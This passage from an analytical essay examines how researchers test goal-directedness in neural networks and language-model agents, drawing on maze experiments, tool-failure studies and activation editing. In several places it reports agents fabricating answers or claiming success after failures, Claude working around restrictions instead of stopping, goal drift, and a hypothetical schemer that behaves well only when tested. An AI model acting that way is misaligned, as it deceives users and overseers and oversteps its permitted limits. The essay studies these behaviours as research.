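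The earlier calculation fails badly here. If the network reaches the cheese in 71 of 100 typical mazes, and we count the other 29 as visits to the corner, the odds in favour of the cheese are 19⁴², a number with 54 digits. But a network that pursued the cheese and reached its end 95 per cent of the time would have missed it about five times, not 29. The odds show only that the cheese hypothesis is less wrong than the corner hypothesis.

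Mini and colleagues found a better hypothesis, based on the layout of the mazes. They could predict with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, using three distances, such as the distance from the cheese to the fork. Cheese that was close in a straight line attracted the network more, even after they accounted for the length of the path. They concluded that the network has several goals and that the situation affects which one it pursues.

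These results fit Belrose and Pope's rules of thumb quite well. A realist can also describe them as two inner causes in competition, like the rival ideas in James's psychology. The percentages don't favour either description, but they do count against assuming that such a network has a single end, as the coin-or-wall calculation did.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the question of which end a network pursues with the question of which objects it prefers. They trained 108 networks to reach objects in small mazes. Some networks had one target, such as a red cross, and others had first one target and then another. They then offered the networks all 276 pairs of objects from 24 combinations of colour and shape, and ran 100 trials with each pair.

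For each network, Brown and Young gave every object a score, so that the difference between two scores determines how often the network chooses one object over the other. With a difference of 1, the network chooses the higher-scoring object about 73 per cent of the time, and with a difference of 2, about 88 per cent. No set of scores could fit a network that preferred a cross to a ring, a ring to a diamond and a diamond to a cross. Scores based on some of the pairs correctly predicted the favourite in 89.73 per cent of the others. Training had not required this consistency, because most of the networks' training had never made them choose. The result is some evidence that their behaviour outside training is not just a jumble of unrelated habits.

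The networks also kept some attachment to their first target after training on a second. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training raises the current target to a fixed value. Suppose that every feature starts at 0, all are equally easy to learn, and the fixed value is 4. Then:

1. Training on a red cross adds 2 to red and 2 to cross.
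2. A red ring is now worth 2 already, because it is red. Training on it has to add only 2 more, so red rises to 3 and ring to 1.
3. A red cross is now worth 5 and a red ring 4. The network therefore prefers its old target to its latest one.

In Brown and Young's experiments, some features were easier to learn than others, and shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite when a network they had trained to reach a yellow line took a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. One experiment is therefore not a safe guide to which feature a network will follow in another. Brown and Young also trained each network only once, and a version of their model that ignored the order of training did nearly as well as the full one.

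### Taking the target away

Scheffler's cat kept watching a hole with no mouse behind it. A network can be tested in a similar way, by removing its target and seeing what changes. The system trained on CoinRun includes a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates for 950 images with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

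Removing the cheese from a maze has a clearer effect on behaviour. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, a longer account of the maze research, reports that when an edit to the network's workings stops it responding to the cheese, it mostly heads for the top right, and often acts as though the cheese were not there. Going where cheese used to be resembles the cat's behaviour at the hole, but the network isn't waiting for anything to appear, since it sees the whole maze at once and has no memory from one step to the next. It also sometimes goes to the corner when the cheese is visible elsewhere, which a search for cheese wouldn't explain. Removing a target is therefore most informative when combined with moving it.

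An experimenter can remove a language model's reason for taking an intermediate step. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid described in text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key.

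This resembles the devaluation tests on rats, with a useless key in place of a sickening pellet. The model mostly passes, since the drop from 100 per cent to 17 means that fetching the key depended mostly on the door. The remaining 17 per cent looks like habit, but the instructions had explained what keys are for, and mentioning a key may have prompted the model to fetch it. In another test, one of two equally short routes had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs, whereas an indifferent agent would presumably do so in about half.

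The CoinRun study included a stronger case of a means becoming an end. Langosco and colleagues trained a network in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, rewarding it for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checked for this kind of failure by counting the keys the network held. No test maze had more than three chests within reach, so a network carrying more than three keys was probably still competent but overvaluing keys, rather than just lost.

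### Carrying on when success is impossible

A different test leaves the end in place and removes every means of reaching it. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, tested language models that complete tasks with software tools, such as one that makes payments. For each task, they hid the tools that every successful attempt had used. A check of 283 of the altered tasks confirmed that about 94 per cent were impossible. The models had instructions to decide first whether a task could be done, and to stop if it couldn't. Of nine models, the best wrongly went ahead with 23.5 per cent of the impossible tasks and the worst with 73.9 per cent.

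McDougall counted continued striving as a mark of purpose, but here it is hard to interpret. A model may go ahead because it pursues completion of the task and has misjudged its tools, as Romeo might start up a wall that is too high for him, or because it usually goes ahead. When Cheng and colleagues divided the work between one model that planned and another that carried out the plan, the average rate of wrongly continuing fell from 54.6 to 17.5 per cent. This suggests that much of the persistence came from poor judgement about the means and is therefore weak evidence about the end.

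A model's behavior when it gets stuck may reveal more about its end. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes agents that met impossible tasks and invented buttons that weren't on the screen, filled in the wrong fields, or reported success too early, although they could have reported the problem. Russell's first mark of directed activity was that it stops when it reaches the goal. If an agent stops once it has reported success, its end could be either the report or the completed task. When a task is possible, the two nearly always occur together, so ordinary tasks can't show which one the agent pursues, just as ordinary CoinRun levels can't show whether an agent pursues the coin or the wall. But an agent that has misread the screen would also sincerely report success, so an experimenter has to establish that the agent had registered the problem.

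All these tests work only if the system doesn't behave differently because it is being tested. That is a safe assumption for a CoinRun network. But a schemer of the kind Carlsmith describes would take the coin wherever the experimenter put it, if it recognised the test and expected good behaviour to serve its own goal later. An honest coin-collector would also take the coin every time, so the results wouldn't change the odds between the two hypotheses, however many levels the experimenter ran. To tell the two apart by behaviour, the experimenter would need a situation in which the schemer thought that nobody was checking.

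## Passive tendencies, borrowed purposes and inner goals in networks

Asking which end a network pursues assumes that it pursues one. Critics of the earlier definitions could dispute that assumption in three ways. The network may only be settling into a resting state, as a marble does in a bowl. Its purpose may belong to its makers, as the torpedo's did to the navy. Or nothing inside it may represent an end.

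Language models that use tools are a hard test of these objections. Such a model writes a command, such as one to search a database or book a flight. An ordinary program runs it and returns the result as text, which the model reads before writing its next command.

### An error message and another route

Suppose an agent of this kind has to book a flight, and its first call to the airline's booking tool fails. The tool may be briefly overloaded, in which case the same call will work a second time. The airline may have renamed one of the details in the call, such as the date, so that only a call with the new name will work. Or the airline may have withdrawn the tool and switched on a replacement, which is off at all other times. The next call can then turn out in nine ways:

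| Next call | Tool overloaded | Detail renamed | Tool withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same call again | booked | fails | fails |
| Same tool, new name | fails | booked | fails |
| Replacement tool | fails | fails | booked |

In Sommerhoff's terms, the fault is the coenetic variable. It determines the environmental state, which is the call the airline's system will accept next, and through the error message it influences the response, which is the call the agent makes. The booking is the result. If the agent would have made the right call after each of the three faults, its calls are directively correlated with the state of the airline's system.

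The marble in the bowl also kept to a diagonal like this one, and only the independence condition excluded it. The agent meets that condition, because an experimenter can rewrite the error message without changing the airline's system. An agent whose tool is merely overloaded then reads that the tool is gone and calls a replacement that isn't switched on. This is easy to arrange. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), which examines whether agents retry, fix a call or stop after a failure, surveyed the software that runs language models and found none that rewrites or annotates failed results before they reach the model.

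The match between faults and calls needs explaining, as it did for the tank with the motorized valve, because the same network would have produced gibberish in response to the error message before training. This is true even if, as a critic might argue, the network's weights tie its next command to the error message as firmly as the bowl's slope ties the force on the marble to its position.

The agent is therefore not a marble, but this is a modest achievement, because a short script with three rules would also fill the diagonal, just as a marksman could shoot from a card. The agent's advantage over the script must lie in the range of faults it can handle, which experiments have found to be uneven.

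In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) gave six models 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, and introduced at most one fault per run. Timeouts, missing tools and renamed details produced explicit errors. The fourth kind of fault returned a plausible but false value, such as a number that was 20 to 60 per cent off, while the tool's own records stayed correct. The agents treated explicit errors as a problem in 91.3 per cent of runs, but false values in only 58.8 per cent. They also reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of runs without an introduced fault, partly because the simulated services produce some errors of their own. Testing these agents only with explicit errors would therefore have overestimated how well they notice faults.

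After a fault, agents made at least three consecutive calls to one tool in as many as 22.2 per cent of runs. They rarely repeated exactly the same call, so few were pressing against the obstacle like James's iron filings. But variation alone did not help much. Models that reason at length before acting changed their next action 10.4 percentage points more often than their sister models, yet they detected fewer faults and recovered no more often.

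Kraishan counted a run as a recovery if it left everything in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3 per cent of the time. Compared with that figure, only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery, to 39.9 per cent. False values made no clear difference, although the agents often overlooked them. The underlying records were still correct, so an agent could miss a false value and finish as usual if no later step depended on it. Finishing this way does not show that the agent can correct for a fault.

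Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four agents in 2,100 runs using nine kinds of fault. Correct recovery ranged from 19 to 68 per cent, and between 6 and 26 per cent of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. How an agent failed depended more on the kind of fault than on the model. Outright refusals tended to lead agents to admit failure, while partial data led them to invent answers in up to 38 per cent of runs. Giving one figure for how directed an agent is therefore makes little sense without listing the obstacles, which Sommerhoff's definition already required.

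Some obstacles, such as restrictions on what a model may do, are also instructions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's model Claude mostly worked around restrictions instead of stopping. Completing the task is the obvious end to attribute to Claude, but an agent would act the same way if it tried another route after *any* failure because that usually worked in training, or if it mistook the restriction for a malfunction.

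An experimenter could separate these possibilities by telling the agent halfway through that nobody needs the result any more. This should stop an agent that pursues the task, but not one that tries again out of habit. Another test would offer a permitted route as easy as the forbidden one. An agent that cares only about the task would have no reason to prefer either. The workarounds do show that, if the model recognised the restriction as a restriction, obeying it did not outweigh the model's other ends.

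### Ability and its use

An agent that fails to get past an obstacle may be unable to do so, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they measure it as:

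GD = (actual score − random score) ÷ (score with full use of ability − random score)

A model scores 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow, even if it does the task badly, and 0 if it does no better than chance. Lee and McShea's measure of persistence has the same form, but it gives a 1 only for perfect performance.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model can measure each block as often as it likes, but the readings are noisy, with a typical error of 10 per cent. For an 8-centimetre block, one reading is typically off by 0.8 centimetres, while the average of nine is typically off by less than 0.3.

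Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If there are five blocks to choose from, the two tallest make a tower of 17.5 centimetres on average. Suppose a model measures the blocks well enough to average 17 centimetres, but its towers average 16.2. Its goal-directedness is then (16.2 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.6.

To find the figure that corresponds to 17 here, Everitt and colleagues first gave each model only the measuring task and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 choices by adding similar errors to the true heights and picking the two blocks that seemed tallest.

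There were three other tasks. In one, the model was given the heights of the blocks and had to divide the blocks into two towers as nearly equal as possible. In another, it also had to build the towers, while the program replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted with an extract from Wikipedia. The last task combined measuring, planning and building.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went on to build a poor pair of towers. GPT-4o could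 build specified towers almost perfectly, but did no better than the others when it also had to work out which towers to build.

Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its abilities allowed.

Everitt and colleagues also tested persistence directly. They asked each model to build a tower of 15 blocks, made it collapse at a certain height, and recorded whether the model rebuilt it. Apart from the Gemini models, models that scored higher on the main tasks were also more likely to rebuild. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the main tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects a fairly stable property of each model.

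It is less clear what that something is. The score measures only how directed a model is towards the goal in the prompt, and, as Everitt and colleagues point out, training may also have taught the models to be brief and finish promptly. A model that measures each block once may be fully directed towards building a passable tower quickly. The multiple-goals difficulty therefore arises in measuring how purposeful a system is, as well as in identifying its purposes. The method also depends on models doing their best on the separate steps. If they hold back there too, their scores come out too high. The scores are weak evidence about today's agents, since newer models have replaced the eight tested and the study left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the program's replies.

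In their 2026 study of GPT-OSS-20B, Arghal and colleagues used a different method to distinguish inability from lack of direction. They first checked that the model wasn't just tending to move in one direction, as the CoinRun network did. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance. They then tested whether its bad moves would have been good ones if the grid had matched the model's representation of it.

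This required access to the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. Arghal and colleagues trained a small second network, called a probe, to infer the contents of each grid square from these numbers. The probe was right about roughly 70 per cent of the squares, and it placed the goal less than two steps from its true position on average. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9 per cent would have been right on the grid the probe decoded.

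This suggests that many of the failures came from the model's inaccurate map of the grid rather than from a failure to pursue the goal. The evidence is weaker than the percentage implies, though, because on an open grid two of the four moves often lead closer to the goal, so a wrong move will often fit an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, the model's moves also matched the real grid slightly better than the decoded one.

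### Ends from training and from prompts

Even a fully goal-directed model might only be serving someone else's end, because a company decides what to reward in training and a user writes the prompt. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that whether a system has goals of its own depends on how it learned to do what it does.

Butlin begins by separating goals from functions. A heart has the function of pumping blood but no goal. He thinks the same is true of AlexNet, a 2012 network that labels pictures. It learned by supervised learning, in which the trainer supplies the correct answer for each picture and a program adjusts the weights to bring the network's answer closer to it. Calling one picture a panda has no effect on which picture comes next, so AlexNet could never learn to give an answer for the sake of what would follow.

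Reinforcement learning is different, because each action affects the next situation and the reward may come much later. Butlin's main example is Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of the value of each action and corrects it by this error:

error = R + γ × (value of the best next action) − (present estimate)

R is the immediate reward, and γ is a discount for delay, say 0.9. Suppose a network can either take a coin worth 3, which ends the game, or pick up a key that is worth nothing itself but opens a chest worth 10. All the estimates start at 0, and each correction removes the whole error.

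1. The network picks up the key. It gets no reward and expects none, so the value of the key stays at 0. It then opens the chest, and the value of opening the chest rises to 10.
2. In the next game it picks up the key again. The error is now 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the value of the key rises to 9.
3. The coin is worth only 3. From now on the network prefers the key, although the coin pays more at once.

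The network therefore takes the key because of what the key leads to. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour and holds that a system has goals only if it learned its behaviour through a process that is sensitive to such consequences.

This partly answers the charge that the network's purpose is borrowed. The designers decided that the chest was worth 10, but they didn't tell the network to fetch the key. A thermostat's designers, by contrast, built in both its purpose and its response. But Ashby's homeostat also found its own means to an end that its designer had fixed, so Butlin needs a further argument to show that the end belongs to the network. He argues that feedback creates a standard by which the whole system's conduct succeeds or fails, much as natural selection gives hearts a function. An end can come from outside a system and still be its own, as with the sheepdog.

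Butlin denied in 2022 that language models such as GPT-3 had goals. They had learned to predict the next word of existing texts, and their predictions did not change those texts. When people use such a model to write, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, but its training had not taught it to take advantage of this. Some later models have also learned by reinforcement to complete long tasks with tools. During this training, a model's first tool call affects what it reads next, and the reward depends on how the whole sequence turns out. By Butlin's test, such a model has goals. It keeps them after training ends and it is released, because Butlin thinks that whether a model has goals depends on how its behaviour came about.

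The emphasis on history has an awkward consequence. Butlin says that a second network trained by supervised learning to copy the first one's commands would have no goals, even if it copied them perfectly. Its commands would be useful, but its training would have taken no account of what they were useful for.

The philosopher Fred Dretske, whose theory Butlin builds on, also required learning. Butlin reports that Dennett objected, asking why the connection between inner states and behaviour must come from learning rather than from evolution or design. The objection is stronger if the copy can also get round obstacles that the first network never met. We could then predict the copy's behaviour by working out which commands achieve the end, without knowing how they were learned.

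Butlin replies that an account based only on present causes can't easily distinguish AlexNet from a game-playing network, since neither does much reasoning before it produces an output. But an experimenter can distinguish them by testing for varied means. The game-player's route can be blocked to see whether it takes another, whereas AlexNet's label leads to no further result that could be blocked. The same test does not distinguish the game-player from its copy. If the criterion is read as a definition of purpose, the two have the same purpose, whereas Butlin would have to treat the copy as a false positive.

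Butlin also says explicitly that he isn't describing what it is to have a goal in mind, or to act from a goal instead of a habit. The rats that kept pressing for spoilt food after 500 rewarded presses could have goals in his sense. The CoinRun network's goal would presumably be the coin, even while the network runs past it. We can use Butlin's theory to identify the standard by which that network is failing, but we need other evidence to predict where it will go.

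An end given in a prompt seems more borrowed than one from training, because a user can replace it with a single sentence. With the same weights, a model may book a flight one minute and build a pair of towers the next, much as a thermostat maintains whatever temperature is set on its dial. On this view, only the disposition to take up users' ends belongs to the model.

The prompt doesn't completely control an agent's goal, however. *Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of goal drift in language-model agents, had agents work on an intermediate goal before returning to the one in their prompt. The longer the intermediate phase, the more the goals they stated at the end departed from the prompt. Without other pressure, fewer agents stated a changed goal, and those that did nearly always combined the intermediate goal with the original. Arghal and colleagues suspect that a similar conflict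 explains why their model was drawn to useless keys, since training may have associated keys with progress in games.

An agent that drifts like this is no longer simply carrying out its user's purpose, just as the torpedo that turned back towards its own submarine was not carrying out the navy's. But this doesn't answer Jonas's objection. An animal that keeps failing to find food dies, whereas a language model's continued existence doesn't depend on whether it manages to book flights. Training does change a model that fails, but it would be odd to call the change an injury. Present networks lack purpose if having one requires that something be at stake for the system, but they can have it if the system only has to steer towards an end whether or not anyone else still wants that end.

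### Editing the inside of a network

Okasha thought that goal-directed processes would form a natural kind only if they shared an inner state that represents the goal and helps to bring it about. Such a state is hard to find in a cat, and harder still to change without disturbing the rest of the animal, but a researcher can read and replace any activation in a neural network.

Mini and colleagues did this with the maze network that sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes for the top right corner. About halfway through, the network computes 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. They found 11 channels whose high values follow the cheese around the maze. To test whether these channels affected the network's moves, they replaced the channels' values with those from a different maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a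 different place in the two mazes, compared with 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

They then raised a single activation in one of these channels, and the network often ignored the real cheese and headed for the part of the maze that corresponded to that activation. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, chose a target square and calculated the typical probability, at each step, that the network would stay on the direct path to it. In small mazes this probability was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. It was higher still when they put real cheese on the square, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese.

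With the cheese removed, the network headed for something that existed only as an edited number. This is a clearer case of an absent goal than Scheffler's cat, because we know which inner state replaces the missing object. The state also meets Ward's requirement for a directive representation reasonably well, since the same edit can lead to different moves in mazes with different walls.

But the edit may have changed what the network registers without changing its aim. The channels track where the cheese is, so altering them is like turning the marksman's flag by hand. In Taylor's terms, the experiment would then have given the network a false belief and left its desire for cheese unchanged. Taylor's distinction may not apply to a network this simple, in which "the cheese is there" and "go there" could be the same state. Either way, the experiment doesn't show that the network has a desire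 that someone could change without changing its beliefs.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, edited the means instead. They studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character must push four boxes onto four targets. The character can't pull, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to finish. Bush and colleagues used simple probes to read off, for each square, whether the character would later step on it and from which direction. They could also read off each box's future path. The decoded routes improved when the network had extra time before its first move, as one would expect if it was planning.

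Researchers built levels with a short route, which the network took by default, and a long one. They then added numbers to the network's activations that marked the squares on the short route as ones the character would never enter, and marked the start of the long route with the direction to take. An edit counted as a success only if the network both took the long route and solved the puzzle.

| Edited layer | Character takes the long way | Same, with random edits | Box takes the long way | Same, with random edits |
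|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits therefore acted like a wall that existed only inside the network, and the boxes still reached their targets. This is the closest counterpart to Pflüger's amputations, where the frog still wiped off the acid after losing its usual means of doing so. Both experiments have the weakness that the experimenters gave guidance. Pflüger sometimes pressed the frog's good foot against its thigh to show it the way, and Bush and colleagues pointed the network towards the long route. A stricter test would only block the short route and leave the network to find the long one.

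Neither experiment is equivalent to devaluation, because neither changed how much the end was worth. Mini and colleagues came closest when they recorded the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese, then subtracted it. This made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, but often because it behaved as if the cheese weren't there, whereas a rat that has gone off sugar pellets can still see them.

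*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes two ways to devalue an outcome for an artificial agent. The experimenter can set the reward to zero in a separate training phase, or tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The maze network can't process such a statement, and retraining would change its weights, perhaps including those that produce the habit under test. A language model can process the statement, but it might then stop because such statements usually precede stopping in its training texts. The paper therefore warns that a simple task can be solved in many ways, so the agent's behaviour alone reveals little about how it solves the task, and the experiment has to rely on interventions inside the agent.

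A network's training method is not a reliable guide to whether it acts out of habit. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review, describes research that treats goal-directed control as planning with a model of the surroundings, and habit as control without one. The Sokoban network learned by a method with no built-in model of the game, but it still plans. Planning a route also does not show that the network would stop if the targets lost their value.

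A goal realist can cite the maze network as support. Changing one number out of 32,768 gives the network a new destination, and the rest of the network finds a way there, which is roughly what one would expect of the goal slot that Belrose and Pope thought unlikely. A reductionist can reply that a rule of thumb such as "approach cheese if it's close" also depends on information about where the cheese is, so the same edit would redirect a bundle of such rules. This information is also spread over at least 11 channels, edits fail to send the network to some places, and the pull of the top right corner remains. Mini and colleagues also found a set of changes that made the network more likely to go to that corner. If a slot held that goal, reversing the changes should have made the network less likely to go there, but it didn't.

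The results challenge the view that a network must have one replaceable goal that controls everything it does. They equally challenge the reductionist view that talk of goals describes only outward behaviour, because researchers found particular inner states and used them to change that behaviour in predictable ways.

The evidence is thinner for language models. Arghal and colleagues could decode a rough position for the goal from GPT-OSS-20B, but the model may not use the information that a probe can read. They also replaced activations with those from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. This changed the model's choice of move only when they did it in every layer at once, and only in the part of the input that describes the grid or at the last position before the model names its move. Replacing the grid description's activations in every layer is close to showing the model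 a different grid, and replacing those at the last position is close to giving it a different answer, so neither edit isolates a state in between that represents where the model is trying to go.
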